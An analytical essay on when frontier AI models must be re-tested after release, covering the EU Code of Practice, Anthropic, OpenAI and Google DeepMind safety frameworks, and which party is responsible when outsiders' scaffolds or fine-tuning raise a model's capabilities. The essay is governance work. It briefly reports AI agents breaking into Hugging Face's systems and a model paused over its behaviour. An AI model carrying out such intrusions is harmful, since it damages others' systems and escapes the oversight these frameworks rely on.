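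Because the "state of the art" changes over time, an assessment in July should not just repeat the tests from January. However, the Code allows providers to reuse earlier results. If a much better scaffold has appeared since January, the old hacking score no longer shows what attackers could do, and the provider should replace it. The provider could still keep its January analysis of how a biological attack might unfold if nothing relevant had changed.

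The provider must generally also involve independent external evaluators in these tests. If it searches early and still can't find qualified evaluators, it can go ahead without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers a workshop the AI Office held on what makes an evaluator qualified and independent.

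### Relief for models similar to a safe one

Repeating the full process for a small variant of a model that the AI Office already knows about would waste effort, so Appendix 2 lets a provider compare a model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must have completed the full process with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025. The provider must know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards, and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

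The new model counts as similarly safe or safer for a given risk if three conditions hold. The provider foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The provider knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk. The provider can then skip external evaluation and, if the model qualifies for every identified risk, the six-month update.

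Two models that score similarly at one level of inference compute may improve by different amounts when given more. For example, both may solve 20% of a set of hacking tasks with a small token budget, but with a large budget one may reach 30% and the other 60%. The Code requires a wide enough safety margin in these comparisons, so a careful provider would test at several budgets before claiming the relief.

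If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped. For example, if a new scaffold shows that the reference model is dangerous, a similar model could stay on the market with a reduced assessment for up to six months, even though it may well gain from the same scaffold. However, the scaffold should normally count as a separate ground for updating the similar model's report, which would require the provider to act sooner.

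### One model from January to July

The following example uses invented numbers. On 12 January 2027, a signatory releases a hosted model, its most capable so far. The model solves 30% of the company's hacking tasks. The company considers 60% dangerous and keeps a margin of 15 percentage points, so it regards any score above 45% as unacceptable without further safeguards. In its Model Report, the company states that a public scaffold that raises the model's score above 45% would undermine its justification.

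The company wants to give customers ten times as many tokens per task from 15 March. This is a deliberate change, so if it is material, the company must finish a full assessment and update the report first. Allowing 20 business days for evaluation, it has to start by 15 February, or earlier to leave time to analyse the results. With the larger budget, the model solves 38% of the tasks. The risk is still acceptable, and the new limit takes effect on schedule.

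On 10 May a hobbyist publishes a scaffold for the model. The company finds it a week later while monitoring software repositories, and the model scores 50% with it on a quick test. This meets the condition in the Model Report. Twenty business days of testing would last until 11 June, and the company might finish the report by the end of that month. Because 50% is already above its limit, the company should protect the public in the meantime, for example by restricting advanced hacking requests to vetted users.

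The six-month date, counted from release, is 12 July. If the company had sent no updates since January, it would now have to send one unless an exception applied. But under the Code, the six months probably run from the most recent report, because the first exception depends on whether the model has changed since that report. The June update would therefore move the next date to December.

Under this way of counting, the company's March update would have moved the six-month date from July to September even if the company had never noticed the scaffold. The hobbyist's scaffold could then have been public for four months before the company reached a fixed date for reassessing the model. The AI Office could avoid this by saying that an update in response to one change does not postpone the regular assessment.

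### Does an outsider's scaffold change the model's capabilities?

The Code gives a provider little support for arguing that the model's capabilities were the same in May as in March because the hobbyist changed only the surrounding software. Its examples of changes in capabilities and affordances include additional tools and more inference compute, neither of which alters the weights. The glossary also treats versions with access to different tools as versions of the same model, and defines elicitation as work to "systematically enhance" a model's capabilities.

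Even if these examples cover only changes that the provider makes itself, the scaffold is a new way of building the model into an AI system, which is a separate ground for an update. It may also show that the original assessment was inaccurate. Once a provider knows of a scaffold that materially increases the danger, it would struggle to argue that Measure 7.6 doesn't apply.

The argument matters more for the six-month rule, because the first exception lists only capabilities, tendencies and affordances, not new integrations or better evaluation methods. A provider that interprets "capabilities" narrowly could therefore skip the update after a year of progress in scaffolds and prompting, as long as it had not changed the model or its tools. If it had also failed to notice that progress, nothing else in Measure 7.6 would prompt a new test. The AI Office could prevent this by stating that the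 exception covers capabilities under current elicitation methods.

### Are six-monthly updates based on risk?

Companies also objected in principle to regular reporting while the experts were drafting the Code. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that six-monthly reports on "adherence and adequacy" were not risk-based and would divert safety staff to writing redundant documents. It proposed that providers update their Model Reports after a major change in a model's risk profile.

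The paper addressed the second of three drafts, from December 2024, and the final Code partly moves towards its position. Every 12 months, a company must now review whether its safety framework is adequate and whether it has followed the framework. It must do this sooner if it has reason to think that the framework's adequacy or its own adherence has been materially undermined. The six-month interval applies only to the Model Reports of its most capable models, with the three exceptions.

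The objection to the remaining scheduled assessments is still reasonable. Experts who spend a month retesting a model that has barely changed can't spend that month testing a new one or improving safeguards, and a date chosen in advance will often be too early or too late.

But under the paper's proposal, a provider would update its report only after somebody had noticed a major shift. A fixed date makes the provider look for gains even when nobody has reported a problem. This seems worth the effort for the strongest models, where six months may be enough to use up a modest safety margin. The benefit comes from running new tests, so if the provider updates its report every six months but reuses its January scores, the paper's criticism that the documents are redundant will be correct.

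### Who decides whether a change is material?

The provider first decides whether a change is material, and it has an interest in concluding that it is not, since an update costs money and may delay a product. The requirement of "reasonable grounds" limits the provider's freedom somewhat, because the AI Office can ask whether the evidence it had would have led a reasonable provider to doubt its assessment, whatever the company's managers believed.

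To tell whether a new assessment was required, the AI Office needs to know about decisions not to update. Measure 10.1 helps by requiring signatories to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request. A decision that a new scaffold is immaterial arguably belongs in that record, along with the test results behind it.

The Code also addresses who within a company should manage systemic risk. One way to satisfy Measure 8.1 is to have an executive who does not run research or product development monitor how the company handles that risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) provides a legal interpretation of this part of the Code and a checklist. Separating the roles should make it easier to report an inconvenient result, but it doesn't determine how large a capability gain must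 be to count as material.

Outsiders can check very little because signatories have to publish only summaries of their Model Reports, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The public may therefore be unable to tell whether a company judged a new scaffold immaterial or never examined it.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessments in response. Serious incidents are one of the grounds for updating a Model Report, so the answers could show how the companies apply Measure 7.6. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They call on the EU to build the capacity to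 verify those declarations, including evaluation results.

The experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, which would mean a first review in mid-2027. They also wanted the AI Office to issue guidance in the meantime. That guidance could usefully specify how large a gain on a dangerous task counts as material, and how many weeks a provider has to reassess the model after discovering the gain.

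## What have developers promised about re-testing, and have they done it?

Anthropic promised in 2023 to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months, and a year later it extended the interval to six months. Since February 2026 it has promised regular reports on the risks of its released models, without specifying how recent the tests used in those reports must be. Other developers' promises are mostly vaguer, and Google DeepMind has dropped the testing intervals it published in 2024. These policies are voluntary, but they influenced the laws and the Code described above. They are also the best evidence of how scheduled retesting works in practice, because Anthropic has publicly admitted where it fell short.

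### Anthropic's fixed intervals, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, before any other company had a safety framework. That version required a full evaluation whenever effective compute had grown fourfold or three months had passed. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as training operations, so a model that performs like one trained with four times the operations has four times the effective compute. The three-month trigger covered enhancements such as fine-tuning and new tools.

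Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, kept the fourfold compute trigger but extended the time-based trigger from three months to six. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic would first make a quick assessment of new and existing models "as needed". It would then make a comprehensive assessment if automated tests showed a fourfold gain in effective compute, or if "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" had accumulated. A footnote lists better prompting and agent scaffolds among these methods, so a model could become due for re-testing even though its weights had not changed. Anthropic counted calendar months because it had no way to measure how much these methods added to a model's capabilities.

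Anthropic also set out what it would do after a bad result. It had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a dangerous capability unless widely available enhancements advanced surprisingly fast. If it couldn't, it would treat the model as though it had reached that capability and apply stricter protections called ASL-3. Until those were ready, it could block some responses or move users to a weaker model. If no such measure was adequate, it would withdraw the model.

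The rule was ambiguous about older models because it compared each model with "the last model that underwent a comprehensive assessment". Suppose Anthropic fully assessed model A in January and a stronger model B in May. By July, six months of new scaffolds and prompting methods would have accumulated since A's assessment, but only two months' worth since B's. It was unclear whether the policy would then require a new test of A. On the lenient reading, a company that released new models often enough would never have to retest an old one.

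### Anthropic's 2024 self-review

When it published version 2.0, Anthropic also reviewed how well it had followed the first version. The review, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its page of policy updates, lists four shortfalls:

- The most recent evaluations finished three days after the three-month deadline.
- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step, or generating several answers and choosing the best.
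- Anthropic had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale.
- Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy evaluation with what it considered better ones, although on one reading it should have updated the policy first.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The delay was trivial, and Anthropic says it used the extra days to improve elicitation. The two missing techniques are more worrying. Both were public knowledge, and in the earlier GPT-3 example, choosing the best of 100 answers helped as much as increasing training compute at least 26-fold. The gain for Anthropic's models may have been much smaller, and the company considered substantial under-elicitation unlikely. Still, its testers were repeating the evaluation every three months without methods that any competent user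 could apply.

As for the buffer, Anthropic said its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind. It had instead relied on observation and rough estimates, which it thought acceptable as long as capabilities improved smoothly with scale.

These problems led to the longer interval. According to the policy's changelog, the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. According to the review, six months should prevent rushed, lower-quality elicitation. This argument is reasonable because frequent tests give little warning if they miss much of what a model can do.

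The old sixfold margin would also have covered the longer interval. With the four-month doubling time used earlier, a six-month interval needs a margin of about 2.8. But in the same revision that doubled the interval, Anthropic dropped both the sixfold margin, without specifying a new one, and the rule that testers should spend 1% of training compute on elicitation. It promised instead to match the efforts of likely attackers and to make informal forecasts of further gains.

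### Reports instead of tests

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, removed both the fourfold and the six-month triggers. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model it offers to the public and some it uses only internally. In this respect it promises more than the EU Code of Practice requires, because the Code's six-month update applies only to a company's most capable models.

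For each model, Anthropic's report must present evaluation results and other relevant evidence, describe the safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk, though Anthropic can analyse similar models together. In effect, Anthropic must reconsider each model's release at least twice a year, which is part of what a re-evaluation duty would require.

The commitment to test is much weaker. Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, but the policy sets no maximum age for the results. A report in August could therefore rely on a hacking or biology test run in January with the scaffold used at that time. Under version 2.2, by contrast, six months of accumulated enhancements were reason enough to run a comprehensive test.

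Anthropic must sometimes publish a separate analysis of an individual model between Risk Reports. It revised the triggers for these off-cycle updates in version 3.3, from May 2026, and the changelog for version 3.4, from July, lists no further changes to them. In version 3.4, the trigger for public models begins "When we publicly deploy a model that we determine is (1) significantly more capable", compared with all models whose relevant risks Anthropic has already publicly analysed. Anthropic must also publish within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed.

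Neither trigger applies when a released model stays the same and an outsider builds a better scaffold for it. The next chance to address that gain is the next scheduled report. Since version 3.4, a report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. For example, a report published on 1 March 2027 could cover Anthropic's models as of 30 January. If a powerful scaffold appeared on 31 January, the first report that had to take it into account might not come out until 1 September, seven months later.

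The revision in May also made off-cycle updates rarer. Anthropic originally compared a new release with the models in the latest Risk Report, but the comparison now also includes models analysed in system cards, the documents that accompany a release. Suppose the latest Risk Report covers model A, and Anthropic then releases the much stronger model B with a full analysis in its system card. If model C is only slightly better than B, the original wording would still have required an analysis of C because it is far ahead of A, but the current wording does not. This avoids repetition, but a series of small improvements could add up to a considerable gain before the next report.

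The policy also leaves hacking out of its minimum list of risks, which covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 removed the earlier references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without a formal threshold. A Risk Report could therefore omit hacking, even though AISI's hacking tasks provide the clearest measurements of how much a fixed model can improve after release. The Code, however, separately requires Anthropic to analyse large-scale cyberattacks.

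Finally, a bad assessment no longer has a set consequence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether to keep offering the model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report only if the case for continuing depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Anthropic has kept its ASL-3 protections and says in the policy that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it has dropped its general promise to pause.

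### OpenAI

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, a beta version from December 2023, had a stricter compute trigger than Anthropic's. OpenAI said it would evaluate its models as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The framework didn't require tests at fixed intervals, so the promise depended on OpenAI noticing the change.

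The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties all re-testing to events. It covers new frontier models and incremental updates that are unexpectedly more capable. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights, if the earlier report no longer reasonably applies. These triggers are sensible for changes that OpenAI makes itself. But a scaffold that an outsider builds on the model's ordinary public interface is not, on a natural reading, a change in deployment, so the original assessment could remain in place indefinitely.

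OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, but the company's leadership can decide without it. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI planned to publish its reports on capabilities and safeguards with each new model launch. The public would learn the results at launch, with no fixed date for later updates. The article also mentions reports that OpenAI had considerably shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. If so, the initial evaluation left less time to elicit the model's capabilities, which makes re-testing more valuable.

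In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI found that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers, and a more capable model it had not yet released. Both were running with reduced refusals for hacking requests. OpenAI said it would take the results of its investigation to its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee under its Preparedness Framework.

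This was in effect a re-evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol triggered by an incident. It also shows why incidents make poor triggers, since the attack had already hit someone else's systems.

In August OpenAI announced further measures. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident and preliminary evidence that the unreleased Astra might meet the framework's highest danger level for hacking. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company began rewriting the framework and made closer monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% more computing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. These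 measures address risks from models in development but don't set a date for retesting models that customers already use.

### Google DeepMind and other developers

In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it aimed to evaluate its models every time effective compute rose sixfold and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Later versions left these figures out.

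*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's study of twelve companies, gives the best account of what replaced them. It compares versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which the company revised during the study. Version 2.0 listed what monitoring after release should draw on: attempts at misuse, continued testing with the safeguards in place, statistics about the company's own monitoring, and updated threat models. Version 3.0 only mentions "post-market monitoring". The company also went from stating that it "will" update its safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough) to stating that it "may" do so if monitoring makes this necessary. The revision removed the clearest promise of testing after release and left the company to decide whether to respond.

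xAI made similar changes between February and August 2025. It had committed to having outside testers attack its safeguards, but the later text only offers them the possibility of seeing unredacted publications. SaferAI also found many places where "may" had replaced "would". Neither xAI nor Google DeepMind gave a clear justification for its changes. A company may keep or even improve its internal tests while simplifying its public text, but outsiders then have no way to tell.

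Some companies that attract less attention have made firmer promises. Microsoft commits to evaluating models again at least every six months to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools, which is close to Anthropic's old rule. Naver, a South Korean company, promises to evaluate every three months or when performance increases sixfold. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, promises internal reports on its capability evaluations at least every six months. Such promises may be easier to make when a company's models are further from the danger levels, as SaferAI's researchers suggest for companies outside the frontier.

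Meta instead plans to observe how people use its released models to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, and to hold periodic exercises with experts to find new threats. It could add a new field of risk as a result. But SaferAI notes that Meta doesn't define how often it will hold these exercises, and that a new threat counts only if a model can carry out the whole attack.

The table compares the main commitments.

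| Policy | What prompts a new assessment | Fixed interval | Released models | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Fourfold effective compute, or time | Three months | Covered | Overviews of some assessments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Fourfold effective compute, or accumulated enhancements | Six months | Covered "as needed" | Key materials without sensitive details |
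| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Time, or release of a significantly more capable model | Three to six months for reports, none for tests | All public models | Full report with some redactions |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | New frontier model, significant change in deployment, or unexpectedly capable update | None | Covered after such a change | Findings for major deployments |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | After release, monitoring that the company thinks requires an update | None | Possibly | No commitment to publish evaluation results |
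| Microsoft | Progress in enhancements | Six months | Apparently covered | Capabilities, evaluations and risk classification |

### SaferAI's scores

In a study published in December 2025, SaferAI scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the companies could improve considerably by copying one another.

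Two criteria bear directly on re-evaluation: evaluation frequency and accounting for enhancements after training. On evaluation frequency, Anthropic scored 100% as the only company that specified both a time interval and an increase in compute. Naver scored 90%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. On accounting for enhancements after training, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, and seven companies scored 10% or less.

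A company can also learn that a test result is out of date by monitoring outside changes, such as attackers becoming more skilled or elicitation requiring fewer resources. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on this. Meta scored 25% and Google DeepMind 50%, although Google DeepMind had no fixed schedule for testing the effect of such changes.

These scores predate the 2026 revisions. A later edition of the study mentions Anthropic's version 3 but still scores the older policy, with its fourfold and six-month triggers. Anthropic's perfect score for frequency would presumably fall now that the company has dropped both triggers, although its reporting schedule should still earn it some credit. The study scores written commitments, which may not match how often a company actually tests. The researchers acknowledge that the percentages depend on their judgement, but the finding that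 most companies had no regular testing schedule would probably hold under a different scoring method.

### Has retesting changed a company's conclusion?

No developer seems to have published a case in which it retested a released model on schedule, found the model more dangerous than first thought, and changed its conclusion. It may be that no released model has crossed a danger level without its developer noticing, or that few developers have looked, since they usually have a newer and more capable model to test by the time an old one is due for retesting.

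None of the closest cases is one of a developer re-testing a released model because its capabilities might have grown. OpenAI reviewed a released model after the Hugging Face attack, but the attack prompted that review. In July 2026, OpenAI paused and re-evaluated a model because of its behaviour, and that model was only in limited internal use. A second round of tests on Claude Mythos Preview found greater hacking ability, but AISI ran those tests, and it used newer weights.

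Anthropic has kept a promise that resembles re-evaluation. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it was finding it harder to rule out that its models could do the work of a junior AI researcher, so it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. However, the promise applies to new models and gives no date for re-evaluating Opus 4.5.

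There is also evidence that tests can change what Anthropic does. In May 2025 it applied its ASL-3 protections for the first time, as a precaution against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. In a post on version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that in some cases its models had clearly approached a danger level but it could not tell whether they had passed it. Anthropic followed its old policy for handling that uncertainty. Also in May 2025, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by excluding sophisticated insiders, explaining that the threats in question didn't require protection against them. Even with a good explanation, the change is harder to trust because it came so close to the standard's first use.

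### Fixed dates or judgement?

Critics see the move away from fixed triggers as a loss of accountability. A deadline makes a failure visible. Anthropic could report that it was three days late only because it had set a three-month limit. A company that promises to re-test when it thinks this is necessary can hardly break the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle and complains that the change broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions.

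Williams and Freund share some of these worries. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Version 3.0 required an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covered a model capable of dramatically accelerating AI research and had significant redactions. Since version 3.2, from April 2026, Anthropic must also arrange a review whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, though the results may stay private. Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their promises without publishing anything comparable to Risk Reports.

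Anthropic defends itself by arguing that the old rules relied on a better science of evaluation than exists. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more capable models had appeared by the time such studies finished. A rule that requires this kind of evidence every three or six months would be impossible to follow.

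The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that its models had not reached a higher level, because reaching one would have meant very expensive protections or a pause. In a Risk Report, Anthropic can instead admit that the risk is high and explain why it is going ahead anyway. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the revision but became more positive, partly because they prefer honesty about what a company will do to a promise it won't keep. They also note that no other frontier developer explains such decisions in a structured way.

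The argument about candour is fairly persuasive on what should follow from a bad result, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic removed the testing interval. Anthropic had adopted the six-month rule because the 2024 review showed that three months was too short for good elicitation. Laboratory studies are slow, which is a reason to exempt them from the schedule, but testers can rerun automated tasks with a new scaffold and a larger token budget much faster.

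Anthropic could restore most of what it lost by stating in each Risk Report when it obtained each important result, and with what scaffold and budget. Readers could then see whether the report contained new evidence. The policy already provides for an outside reviewer to check, roughly once a year, whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. That reviewer could also check whether test results exceed a maximum age, without judging how dangerous a model is.

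Even a precise promise to re-test may not be legally enforceable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and says its *Responsible Scaling Policy* is voluntary. OpenAI likewise has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose risk tiers cover the same main fields as the EU Code. To enforce re-testing, a regulator therefore needs to ensure that the re-testing interval appears in the document the law covers.

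## Who must re-test when someone other than the developer raised the capability?

Under EU rules, an outsider who makes a released model more dangerous almost never has to test it. Suppose a model solves 35% of a set of hacking tasks, and its developer considers 60% dangerous. A three-person firm then publishes a scaffold that raises the model's score to 65%, or a hobbyist gets the same result by fine-tuning a downloaded copy over a weekend. Both cases are plausible, because outsiders have already produced large benchmark gains with models they did not train. The firm and the hobbyist used little or no training compute and may not know how to test for dangerous abilities. The developer knows how to run such tests but may never have heard of the firm or the hobbyist.

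### The one-third rule

The AI Act recognises that people can modify a general-purpose model into a new one, but it doesn't specify when the modifier takes on a provider's duties. In its guidelines, the European Commission takes the view that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

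For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is therefore 10^25 FLOP. The table shows how far ordinary modifications fall below it.

| Modification | Training compute | Share of the threshold | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | 0 | 0% | No |
| Fine-tuning with 0.01% of the original compute | 3 × 10^21 | 0.03% | No |
| Fine-tuning with 1% | 3 × 10^23 | 3% | No |
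| Fine-tuning with 10% | 3 × 10^24 | 30% | No |
| Further training with 34% | 1.02 × 10^25 | 102% | Yes |

If the computing for the original training run cost $150 million, a modifier would have to spend about $50 million at the same prices before the rule applied. A scaffold involves no training, so it counts as zero toward that threshold, however much it adds to the model's abilities. Running the scaffold may take a lot of compute, but the rule doesn't count compute used for inference.

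Many developers keep their training compute secret. If a modifier cannot know or estimate the figure, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. Oddly, someone who uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the model in the table becomes a provider only if the original figure is unknown. For a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and outside the systemic-risk category, the fallback threshold is ninety times lower than the usual one, so fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute would exceed it. The modifier would then have a provider's documentation duties, limited to the modification, but no duty to test for systemic risks.

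If a modifier passes the threshold with a systemic-risk model, the modified model also counts as having systemic risk, so the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and mitigate the risks like any other provider of such a model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently qualify and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking. Because the threshold is "indicative", the Commission has some room to treat a smaller modification as significant. But in its general FAQ, it says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it equates with passing the one-third mark.

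Setting the threshold relative to the original model makes sense because fine-tuning on a given amount of data takes more computation for a large model than for a small one. A single absolute figure would treat the same fine-tuning differently depending on the model's size. The Commission also argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification large enough to cross the threshold will change the systemic risk. That is plausible, but the provider may not be able to foresee the effects of smaller modifications either. Davidson and colleagues showed in their review that even cheap fine-tuning can bring large gains. The rule therefore relies on the amount of computation the modifier used, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the resulting model is.

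The guidelines also don't say whether to add up the work of several people. If four hobbyists each build on the previous one's version, using 10% of the original compute each time, the final model has had 40% more training compute than the original, but none of the four has used close to a third of the original compute.

It can be unclear who made a modification. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through a programming interface, where the customer supplies the data and the developer keeps the weights. The Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification. If the Commission treats the developer as the modifier, the duty to re-test falls on the company best able to do it.

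Below the threshold, any duty to assess systemic risks stays with the original provider. If its model is not in the systemic-risk category, nobody has that duty unless the Commission designates the model.

### What each candidate can see, test and change

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, use "downstream developer" for anyone who fine-tunes, scaffolds or otherwise modifies another developer's model. They point out that the original and downstream developers each control only part of the result. The original developer can't predict every modification, and the downstream developer may know little about how the model was made and may accidentally disable a safeguard. The table extends this comparison to the other parties that might be required to re-evaluate a model.

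| Candidate | What it can see | What it can test | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Training history, earlier test results, and use of its hosted models | The model with and without safeguards, and any scaffold it can obtain | Its hosted service and its later releases |
| Modifier | Its own changes and what they are for | The modified version, often without specialist testers | Its own version, but not copies that others have downloaded |
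| Builder of an AI system | The system's tools, customers and actual use | The complete system | Tools, permissions and customer access |
| Cloud host | Who rents the computers and how much they use | Very little, unless it also develops models | Customers' accounts and the copies it hosts |
| Public institute | Results from several developers, and sometimes classified information | Open-weight models, and others if it has access | Nothing directly, unless it has a regulator's powers |

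The original developer of a hosted model is the best placed to re-test it, though no candidate has everything the job requires. The developer has the earlier results to compare with, employs the testers and can act on what they find. Its position is much weaker once the weights are public, because it can no longer control the model, although it can still test it.

### Too many modifiers

Making every modifier test its own version seems fair, because the modifier caused the change, and it would let a regulator act against the modifier directly. But the number of modifiers makes this difficult. In early 2025, Williams and colleagues reported that the repository Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. If only one in a thousand needed a full evaluation, and each evaluation took the 20 business days that the EU Code treats as the usual minimum,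 one team would need about 70 years to complete all 900.

Many of these modifiers are individuals, academics and start-ups, for whom a fixed compliance cost is a heavier burden than for a large company. Williams and colleagues worry that some would leave the market or ignore the rules, and that safety work would get worse if many more organisations needed the same few experts. They would regulate a modifier only if it has probably raised a risk to an unacceptable level, and if adding a duty on the modifier to those on the original developer would meaningfully reduce that risk.

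They also suggest a lighter duty that fits re-evaluation well. The original developer tests its model with an allowance for likely modifications and states in its licence which changes would probably exceed that allowance. Modifiers can then rely on the developer's safety case unless they go beyond the stated limits, in which case they have to do more. This is workable for fine-tuning, where the developer can specify an amount of computation or exclude certain kinds of data. It is harder for scaffolds, because the developer can't list designs that don't exist yet.

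A duty on modifiers would also miss the most harmful ones. In March 2025, Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of concrete harm from downstream modifications "surprisingly scarce". Later that year, GTG-1002, a state-sponsored hacking group, built its espionage system, and it would not have complied with a duty to report evaluations.

Weak rules for modifiers alone may do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a game in which a general developer and a specialist first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then chooses how safe and capable its technology is, and the specialist adapts it for a particular use. Across a wide range of settings, weak safety rules for the specialist alone reduced safety, while suitable standards for both led to better safety and performance than regulating neither or only one. The result is theoretical and not based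 on observed companies, but it is a reason to doubt that the original developer's duty can safely shrink whenever someone else takes on a duty too.

### Companies that build systems

A company that sells a product built around someone else's model is easier to find than a hobbyist. Goemans and colleagues call rules for such products "system governance". They see little point in requiring frontier safety tests from the makers of language-learning apps or customer-service agents. But if a product is significantly more capable than its underlying model, they consider its maker best placed to take at least some responsibility, especially in programming, cybersecurity and AI research. The maker can test the whole product and knows which tools it has, which the model's developer would have to guess.

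Goemans and colleagues admit that the relevant companies will be hard to identify. A regulator could start with companies' advertising, since a firm that claims its agent finds more software vulnerabilities than the model alone is in effect announcing a capability gain. This would miss companies that don't advertise their gains, but it would take little effort.

EU law normally makes the builder responsible only for the AI system and leaves responsibility for the model with its original provider. But if the original developer has clearly excluded use of the model in the EU and another company puts it into a product there anyway, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. The company may then have to evaluate a model it knows very little about.

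A rule that made a start-up hand its scaffold's code to the model's developer for testing would give the developer a commercial advantage. The scaffold may be the start-up's most valuable asset, and the developer often sells a competing product. A public institute or an independent evaluator could instead run the scaffold and give the developer only the score and enough detail to design safeguards.

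### Regulating the company instead of the model

Another approach is to give the largest developers duties that cover everything they do. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating companies that spend more than a set amount on developing general AI, for example $1 billion a year. They compare AI companies with banks, whose products can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the business. By contrast, a medicine doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory.

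Under one version of their proposal, a covered company would regularly report whether it had discovered major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model or system that it trains, stores or deploys, and what tests it had used to look for them. Between these reports, it would also disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial capability gain, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new product. This would avoid disputes over what counts as a "substantially modified" model, a term that California's SB 53 leaves developers to interpret.

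Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if a law applies only to models with known dangerous properties, developers have a reason not to look for those properties. A re-evaluation duty that begins only when the developer discovers a gain creates the same incentive. The requirement to disclose tests makes it harder to avoid the duty by not looking, because the company must regularly report which scaffolds and token budgets it tried.

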